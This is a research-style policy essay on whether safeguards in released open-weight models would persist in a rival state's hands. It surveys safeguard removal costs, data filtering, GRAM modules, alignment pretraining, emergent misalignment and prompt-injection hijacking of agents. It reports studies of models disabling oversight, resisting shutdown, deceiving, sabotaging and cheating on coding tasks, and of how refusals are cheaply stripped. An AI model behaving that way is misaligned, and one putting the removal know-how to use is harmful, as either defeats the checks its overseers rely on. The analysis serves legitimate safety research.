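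Published sources don't give a budget for a Chinese military AI program, but the House Homeland Security Committee reports that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing support the leading Chinese developers. Any of these developers could afford many failed attempts to remove a safeguard. That might remain true even if defenses improved a great deal. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while pretraining a model with a billion weights. The model then needed over 20 times as much training to acquire that knowledge as one whose developers had only filtered the data. If a future method made GLM-5.3's safeguards 20 times as expensive to remove, removing them would still cost well under $200,000.

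Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR on the assumption that a tamperer would not use a significant fraction of the computing needed for pretraining, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards instead. This is a sensible assumption about criminals and hobbyists, but a state can afford to train its own model, so tamper resistance can't force a rival state to keep a safeguard. If removing the safeguard cost more than switching to another model, the rival would switch, and capable Chinese models are already free.

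A defense that stopped only hobbyists would still be worth having. In July 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee described findings from a government-backed counterterrorism center that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safety guardrails. Few of them could run a long and uncertain training project themselves, but they don't need to, because one skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone to download. To keep stripped copies out of circulation, a defense has to defeat the most capable person willing to share one. It could protect the public even if it were too weak to stop a state, because a state that removed the safeguards for its own military would probably keep its version secret.

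Inside a rival state, such a defense would matter most when nobody was trying to remove the safety training. A PLA team with a small budget and a short deadline might fine-tune a model on a mixture of military documents, a few of which happened to train it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. This is much closer to the weak tampering that Booster resisted on Qwen3 8B than to a determined attack.

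## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a released model

If a model never learned dangerous material, removing its refusals won't expose any. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to find suitable text and train the model on it, and a few hundred examples are too few to teach a field of science.

Dangerous knowledge has to be left out of the model from the start, because unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge, tends to hide that knowledge without deleting it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested this on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. In one experiment, five of the edits made Qwen3 8B worse at the programming language Perl without much damage to its other programming. In all five cases, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. In another experiment, edited models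 became poor at completing geography facts but still picked the right answer every time when they had to judge each candidate answer with a yes or no.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed material related to biological weapons from a body of text and trained models from scratch on the rest. To avoid handling dangerous information, they targeted published biology that is relevant to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a proxy.

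The filter had two stages. The first was a text search of every training document for key terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had listed from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged, so they passed. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, which discarded those it rated as probably unsafe. The search might flag a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs, but the classifier might then pass it. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

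The team trained a baseline model on unfiltered text and compared it with models trained on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word search flagged, over 8% of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, which kept about half of the flagged documents.

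The standard multiple-choice test of this biology can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than guessing on it. They found no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't show.

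They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the biology at all, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added after training. This is encouraging for the proposal because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident, whereas a rival's engineers would not accidentally restore filtered biology unless their own data contained it.

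### What the 300 million tokens mean

The experiment ran to 300 million tokens of training, which is small in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat that as roughly the amount needed to recover what the filter took away, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more, but they think getting the text is harder. The documents and test questions they used cost the original developers over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

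Retraining can also take much less than 300 million tokens, depending on what counts as recovery. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a model with a billion weights trained on filtered data needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Active suppression during pretraining raised this to about 2.1 million. This measure is likely to make recovery look easier than a question-answering test would, because a model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style before it learns many of their facts.

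Filtering provides little protection when the missing data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations, without any viral proteins. Developers of several released biology models already filter their data this way. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid the effect of the filtering on the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, for less than $80. The computation needed did rise with model size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million weights to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion.

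Filtering individual words and phrases out of the training text can remove more knowledge from a model than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering words and phrases also made it easier to teach refusals afterwards. After the same refusal training, the model declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and was not noticeably more reluctant to answer other questions. Models trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as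 often as medical ones. A state that wanted to release a model with both refusals and missing knowledge would therefore have reason to filter words and phrases rather than whole documents.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding a safeguard after training largely prevented this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could often just read it. The study also has other limits: it tested one size of model, without instruction training, and its models were less capable than other open models of that size.

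### GRAM: storing knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data makes it unavailable to everyone who uses the model, including its developer. A state that wanted a model with that knowledge for its own laboratories and a safer one for release would have to pay for pretraining twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). AE Studio, a software and research company, developed the method with Anthropic and published it in the summer of 2026.

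GRAM belongs to a family of methods called gradient routing, in which the subject of a piece of text determines which weights learn from it. An earlier version, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), reserved some of a model's existing weights for a dangerous subject and set them to zero after training. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network, in one small group, or module, per subject. If $E_1$ is the main block of a layer and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are its modules, the output is

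$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a block is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on.

When the model trains on virology papers, it predicts the next token using both its main weights and its virology module. The module always learns from the result, but the main weights learn only some of the time. On general text, the main weights always learn, and training occasionally includes a randomly chosen module so that the model works well with or without it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which the main weights stay frozen on all text about a dangerous subject. In the main experiment, they learned from such text about half the time, and most of the specialized knowledge still collected in the module. The developer can delete that module from the file before releasing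 it, so people who download the file can't switch the module back on.

To measure how much knowledge the deletion removes, Roland and colleagues compared each model with a baseline trained on everything. They asked how far into its training the baseline had been when it predicted text on a subject equally well. Formally, the compute ratio of a model $M$ on a subject $D$ is

$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{base}}, D)\big)}.$$

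Here $\ell(M,D)$ is the model's loss on text about that subject, and $L_D^{-1}$ converts a loss into the training step at which the baseline reached it. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts this text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Ideally, deletion would bring the ratio close to 0 for the deleted subject and leave it at 1 for everything else.

### The tests of GRAM

The main test used models with 800 million weights and about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialized code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first, filtering, meant training a separate model for each combination of subjects. The second used LoRA adapters to add each subject to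 a filtered model. The third used MaxEnt, an unlearning method, to try to remove subjects from a model that had learned them all. The last column of the table gives the compute ratio after the team tried to restore each deleted subject using about half a million tokens of text on that subject.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
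| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed knowledge of a subject nearly as well as never training on it, but slightly reduced general ability. Unlearning looked best until the retraining reversed most of it. LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM overall but interfered with one another when the team switched on several at once.

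An average ratio of 0.54 for removed subjects means that the model predicted text about them as well as the baseline had after about 8.8 billion tokens. Some of that ability is expected, because predicting a virology paper depends largely on general English and general science, which the main weights are supposed to keep. The ratio also varied widely between subjects. When Roland and colleagues kept only the virology module, it fell to 0.07 for Lisp, but only to 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. LoRA adapters left similar amounts behind, so what remains is probably due more to overlap with general knowledge than to GRAM itself. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with useful ones for any method to separate them.

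GRAM did better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering then treated unlabeled papers on the dangerous subjects as general text and let them through, so its ratio for removed subjects rose to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's ratio was lower apparently because a module that has begun to specialize in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled text about it. This advantage could matter in practice because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

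Removal also appeared to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, kept virology and deleted the other subjects. The ratio for deleted subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest GRAM model to 0.42 in the largest. Retraining raised the smallest model's ratio to 1.09, fully restoring the deleted subjects, but raised the largest model's ratio only to 0.45. Filtered models showed almost the same trend.

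Part of that trend comes from the design of the test. The retraining always used half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. By the team's proportions, the smallest baseline would have seen roughly 2.5 million tokens per subject and the largest about 250 million, so the retraining data equaled a fifth of the original material for the smallest model and a five-hundredth for the largest. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect a better-supplied one to recover at least part of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models still predicted text on the deleted subjects better than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

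Nobody has yet shown how well GRAM works in a model that people would want to use. Roland and colleagues did not test whether instruction tuning would blur the separation between modules. This is a serious gap because a released assistant would need such training. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can help with dangerous tasks, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

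### Missing knowledge and the rival state

A rival government would have little trouble teaching a filtered model about weapons. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used were two passes over the same documents, or about 150 million tokens of distinct text. A million documents would supply that much if they averaged 150 tokens, about one long paragraph each. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first American nuclear weapons, has millions of weapon-related documents in its library, the NSRC, and has built an AI tool to search them. Most of the collection is on paper or film, but the digitized part already came to millions of documents when the NSRC estimated that it had digitized less than a tenth of its physical holdings.

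The comparison is loose, since these are American papers about nuclear weapons and the experiment concerned biology. A rival's archives are secret, and many of the documents may be useless for training. But a state with its own weapons program has presumably kept records of it, and it employs people who can write down what the records leave out. Such a program could easily afford the $200,000 that might deter a small group.

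The state might not need to retrain the model. The agency responsible for American nuclear weapons announced in August 2025 that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network (NNSA 2025). A rival could likewise run a released model beside its secret files and supply the relevant ones with each question. When filtered models were given relevant material in this way, they did well on biology they had never learned. If this failed, the state could still train its own model from scratch.

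Filtering is more useful against people who have neither the documents nor the expertise. Suppose a Chinese company built a popular chatbot on a filtered American model. Users who removed its refusals would still get poor answers about making a pathogen, because the company's ordinary fine-tuning would not have filled that gap. Publishing a version with the biology restored would be harder than publishing one without refusals, because someone would also need the right text and the judgment to choose it. Filtering would therefore help protect people in both countries. It protects less when the subject is easy to look up, or when an agent can search the internet for the user.

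### Why it doesn't help a rival keep control of its AI

Removing weapons knowledge from a model doesn't make it honest about its mistakes or stop it from resisting shutdown. In the laboratory tests where models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, they needed to understand their instructions, plan a few steps ahead and operate a computer, none of which requires knowledge of virology. A rival adopts a capable model for these same abilities, so a developer can't filter them out without removing the reason to download it.

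Filtering out examples of bad behavior doesn't seem to work as well as filtering out facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, trained on text without toxic and harmful material, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better for technical facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. In their view, a model needs no rare information to comply with a harmful request or be rude, and can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere. This hypothesis leaves open whether adding examples of good conduct would work better than removing bad ones.

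Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because a system trying to escape its operators might have to break into other computers, and might find that harder if it knew less about hacking. But GRAM removed cybersecurity less completely than any other subject it reported, and the subject overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A military program would also want to put this knowledge back, since Chinese units have already sought DeepSeek models for simulated intrusions.

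Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model could still limit the damage it did if it escaped, at least until it found the information elsewhere. But if a rival's weapons laboratory had already restored that knowledge, the most worrying system would have it from the start.

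## Teaching good conduct during pretraining

Besides removing dangerous text from the pretraining data, a developer can add text that teaches the model how to behave. Base models usually learn what an AI is like from the internet, which includes many stories about machines turning on their makers and research papers about deceptive AI. Tice and colleagues suspected that models partly imitate the AI behavior described in their training data, so they pretrained a model on documents in which AI systems behave well. The resulting model is the closest so far to a base model that is aligned in the strict sense. The work is also directly relevant to loss of control.

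### The alignment prior

A base model has no fixed character. Depending on how a text begins, it may continue as a pirate, a physicist or an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues define the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. In symbols, it is

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid c, s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ is an action, $c$ is the persona (such as "You are an AI assistant") and $s$ is the situation. Post-training starts from this distribution and reshapes it. A model that already expects an AI assistant to behave well should need less correction, and should have better habits to fall back on if the correction wears off.

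To measure the prior, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI could misbehave, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, even though its own preferences may not survive, or it can make the successor loyal to itself while letting evaluators believe that the successor follows the official specification. Other questions concern flattery, hiding abilities and avoiding shutdown. The team asked each question in eight versions, half with the answers in reverse order, and counted how often the model picked the misaligned answer.

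### What the added documents changed

The main comparison involved four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens at a cost of around $35,000. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well, often after considering the bad option and rejecting it. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots.

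Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the team generated about 2,800 good-conduct documents for each question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Adding the good-conduct documents reduced the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% on the questions with matching documents and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped less, reducing the shares to 31% and 22%, respectively.

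All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the questions with matching documents. The last column gives the results when the model received an opening instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Good-conduct documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
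|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout training | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra final stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Midtraining was the last 9% or so of the base model's training. Adding the documents only then gave about four-fifths of the full benefit in the last column, but only half when there was no instruction. An extra stage of a billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from good-conduct documents, did almost as well as including such documents throughout. A state could therefore apply the method to a base model it already had. Scores on seven standard tests fell by two to four points on average, although the model that saw the documents throughout lost 11 points on two of them.

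A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the ordinary base model's starting rate of 45% was close to chance. It was also the model most inclined to favor an answer because of its position in the list. The documents may have done more to teach it what an AI assistant is supposed to do in such situations than to correct a tendency toward misalignment.

Other models do well on these questions without such documents. Olmo 3 7B, a similar-sized model from the Allen Institute, gave misaligned answers 15% of the time after its normal post-training, or 13% with the instruction. Tice and colleagues copied most of Olmo 3's post-training, but Olmo 3 was trained on far more text and had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored below 1% with the instruction. The controlled comparison shows that the documents changed the models' answers,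 but it doesn't show that a state would gain much by adding them to the training data of a model that already does well.

Two collections of fiction about admirable AI were much less effective than the targeted documents. One consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. Too much of the fiction may have been plot and scenery, or the targeted documents may have worked because they resembled the test. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad conduct also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, at 21% against 34% with the instruction. The team suggests that learning about misbehavior early may make it easier to train away. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

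### Alignment elasticity

One reason to teach good conduct during pretraining is that models tend to drift back towards what they learned then. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Peking University, called this tendency elasticity. It treated a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity has to divide that capacity among its datasets, and it can save the most space by giving priority to the largest.

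Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. The main theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new dataset grows, the model gets worse on both old datasets, but about $k$ times as fast on the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. In the alignment pretraining study, the base models were trained on about 550 billion tokens and the first stage of post-training used about 4 billion, which would make $k$ roughly 140.

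Two kinds of experiment supported the idea. In the first, the team saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Moving a later copy back towards an earlier one was easier than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss, though sometimes by less than 1%. In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety declined faster. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

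If elasticity holds for large models, later training pulls a model back towards the habits it learned in pretraining. This weakens safety training added after pretraining, but it should help a model that learned good conduct during pretraining. However, the good-conduct documents came to only about 5.5 billion tokens, not much more than the first stage of post-training. Under the theorem, elasticity gives their effect special protection only if the model absorbs them into its general picture of how an AI behaves, rather than learning them as a separate small dataset.

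The table above offers some indirect support for elasticity. Without the opening instruction, post-training raised the misaligned share by 4 points for the model that had seen the documents throughout, but by 14 and 18 points for the two that had seen them only late. The direct test was less favorable. Tice and colleagues gave the post-trained models another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions. The good results lasted, but the ordinary model didn't drift back towards its worse pretraining behavior either, so elasticity can't explain why the good conduct lasted in this test. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Tice and colleagues suspected that the content of the documents matters more than when the model reads them, and the strong results from the extra final stage fit that view.

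### Safety pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a related method aimed at refusals. Before training a model with 1.7 billion weights, they scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote the harmful parts. They turned moderately harmful passages into explanations that kept the facts and added context. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains the postcards to a child. They turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which someone refuses a request and explains why, and then into educational articles about why the harmful conduct is wrong.

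All the models then went through instruction training, which included some refusal examples, and fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%, apparently because it had never learned to recognize harmful material. Adding the rewritten passages to the safe text reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding the refusals as well reduced it to 25.1%, and then adding the moral articles reduced it to 20.0%. A state could still filter out a narrow subject such as pathogen design, but this result suggests that it should not remove everything unpleasant.

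The lowest figure, about 8%, came from a further method that a rival could leave out. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker into harmful text during pretraining, so that the model learned to expect the marker near such text. As the model wrote an answer, a search program compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. The search program is separate from the model's weights, so a rival that downloaded the weights could generate text without it and would get a figure closer to 20.0%.

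Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety interventions began during pretraining on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting a fifth of the way through was among the best choices whether the model was tested before instruction training, after it, or after fine-tuning on mathematics. The model again had 1.7 billion weights, and its instruction training again included safety data. The two studies suggest that refusals can better survive a small amount of harmless fine-tuning if the model starts learning them in pretraining. Neither study measured honesty or acceptance of oversight.

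### When the next developer adds no safety data

A rival in a hurry would probably leave out the safety examples that these studies included in post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closest to testing this case. Researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good-conduct documents from the alignment pretraining study, a second on the same amount of the bad-conduct documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

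On the two-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the benefit of good examples mostly disappeared. In conversation, the copy trained on good conduct and the copy trained on bad conduct behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. Reading about AI alignment may have helped them both, whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. The three copies also had about the same average scores on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as tests for secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible coding tasks.

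This result is the strongest evidence against relying on alignment pretraining when a rival is indifferent, because the race argument is about agents that secretly break rules. It isn't decisive, since OpenAI used only one collection of documents and added them late. The researchers note that the effect might last longer if the documents were added earlier or in larger amounts. They also found that scores on nearly all the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, so a rival's training for reasoning might improve some conduct whatever the releasing state had done.

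Better documents might have a larger effect. Anthropic found that documents about its constitution for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved conduct in situations very different from the documents. Teaching Claude why some actions were better worked better than only demonstrating good ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Models given identical alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. However, the documents worked by strengthening the alignment fine-tuning that followed, so a rival that skipped such training would not get this benefit.

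In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training gently contradicts the documents. They invented a shipping world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 practice assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer. In new cases where the approaches conflicted, a model with 110 billion weights that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

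The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and even less often when doing so cost more. In conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its principles would have revealed almost none of the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

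Baines and colleagues tested only one artificial world, ran most conditions only once, and acknowledge that leading companies may have better methods. But a rival's data could easily contain this kind of conflict. Suppose a military laboratory trained a planning system on past exercises, and in one exercise out of fifty the officers had rewarded a fast plan that skipped an authorization step. The training would favor speed over respect for oversight whenever the two conflicted, even though nobody had set out to remove that respect.

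The researchers behind alignment pretraining share some of this concern. Several of them founded Geodesic Research, a nonprofit laboratory, which reports that leading companies now use the approach. Geodesic thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and the main question on its research agenda is whether good priors survive that training.

### Emergent misalignment

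Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025, after finding that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example close to this proposal, in which a defense ministry fine-tunes a model to refuse less and could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems.

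Alignment pretraining has not prevented narrow fine-tuning from making models broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and none was consistently less affected than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on good conduct and then fine-tuned on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity.

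How often this would happen to a rival is uncertain, because the effect is less regular than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found it consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models, mostly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found that it depended heavily on small features of the training data. In one experiment, the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples appeared to cure the model almost at once. The starting model may matter as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. Better pretraining might therefore offer some protection.

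The apparent purpose of the data also matters. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, most of the effect vanished. Chinese units have sought models for propaganda and simulated intrusions, and the training data for such work might give a legitimate purpose or no explanation at all. A model trained to deceive a named enemy in a lawful exercise might be less likely to deceive in other settings than one trained on unexplained examples of deceit. This is a guess, because these studies didn't test military data.

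A careful developer can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned. One that learned to write insecure code was still well behaved after 8 steps of training but not after 40. Correcting a model after it becomes misaligned is less reliable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave them on two of the eight questions when the opening instruction resembled its original coding data. A rival could run the standard test, find nothing wrong and use the model for the kind of task that brings the bad behavior back.

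Some of the researchers behind alignment pretraining are now trying to contain emergent misalignment instead of preventing it. Young describes an experiment with Nemotron 120B, a much larger model. The team midtrained it on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special "quarantine" mode, switched on by an invented word, but are aligned otherwise. The team largely confined misalignment to that mode. If the method requires a developer to label risky training data with the invented word, as its design suggests, a rival would have to know about the word and take the trouble to use it.

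## Which inherited safeguards a rival state would keep

A rival state that downloads a safety-trained model can choose which safeguards to keep, and its choice probably depends on whom each one serves. Refusals stop the model's operators from doing something they want to do, while resistance to hijacking protects them from outsiders. The table shows what a rival would probably decide about six safeguards if it deliberately considered each one.

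| Safeguard | Reason to keep it | Reason to remove or replace it | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing military tasks | Almost none | The military wants the model for these tasks | Remove |
| Refusing weapons questions | Denies the public dangerous help | Obstructs the state's own weapons laboratories | Keep for the public, remove in secret work |
| Political content | Almost none | Conflicts with domestic law and ideology | Replace |
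| Resisting hijacking by outsiders | Protects the system from enemies and criminals | Almost none | Keep and strengthen |
| Honesty towards operators | Commanders need accurate reports | Some of the work involves deceiving other people | Keep in principle |
| Accepting shutdown | Keeps the system under command | A weapon may need to keep working when its radio link is jammed | Keep in principle |

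### What the rival gains from each safeguard

A rival state would probably remove refusals of military tasks first. The PLA-linked researchers who retrained Llama wanted help with intelligence and electronic warfare, so a model that declined such work would have been useless to them. Removing refusals also requires few resources, and a rival would not have to remove them all. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes a way to suppress mistaken refusals, such as refusing to explain "how to kill the lights", with little effect on refusals of harmful requests. On one set of harmless but alarming requests, the method raised the share that a Llama 2 chat model answered from 5.5% to 26.7%. A military laboratory could try something similar with its own vocabulary, though separating the attacks it wants help with from those it doesn't would be harder.

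Whether a rival state kept a model's refusals of weapons questions would depend on who was using the model. No government wants a chatbot to help its citizens make nerve agents, so a civilian company would probably keep these refusals or train its own. Chinese developers already do this to some extent. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released that June. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused in ten tasks that involved building programs to exploit software flaws. A secret weapons laboratory would want even fewer refusals.

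Safeguards on political content are different because Chinese law requires a replacement. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), rules from 2023 require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A company that built a public chatbot on an American model would have to comply.

Changing a model's politics takes very little data. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly changed. Fortune (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama 2 13B. After the model was trained on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news, nearly 80% of its answers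 were more favorable to Beijing than before.

A rival could also leave the weights alone and filter the model's answers. Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B on their own machines, gave it 10,030 politically sensitive prompts, and saw only 13 clear refusals. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, so most of the restriction there probably came from the service around the model. This would be good for the proposal, because a rival that used a filter to handle politics would leave any safeguards in the weights intact.

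Operators have the clearest reason to preserve resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. In 2025 CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. In 2026, none of 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to it succeeded sooner than those on closed American models, but later than those on the other open-weight models tested. The two results come from different developers' models, so they don't establish a trend. But they suggest that a Chinese developer can build this safeguard itself, in which case a rival would gain less by inheriting it. A rival might also regard the releasing state as the most likely hijacker, and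 suspicion of planted behavior is one reason it might avoid foreign weights.

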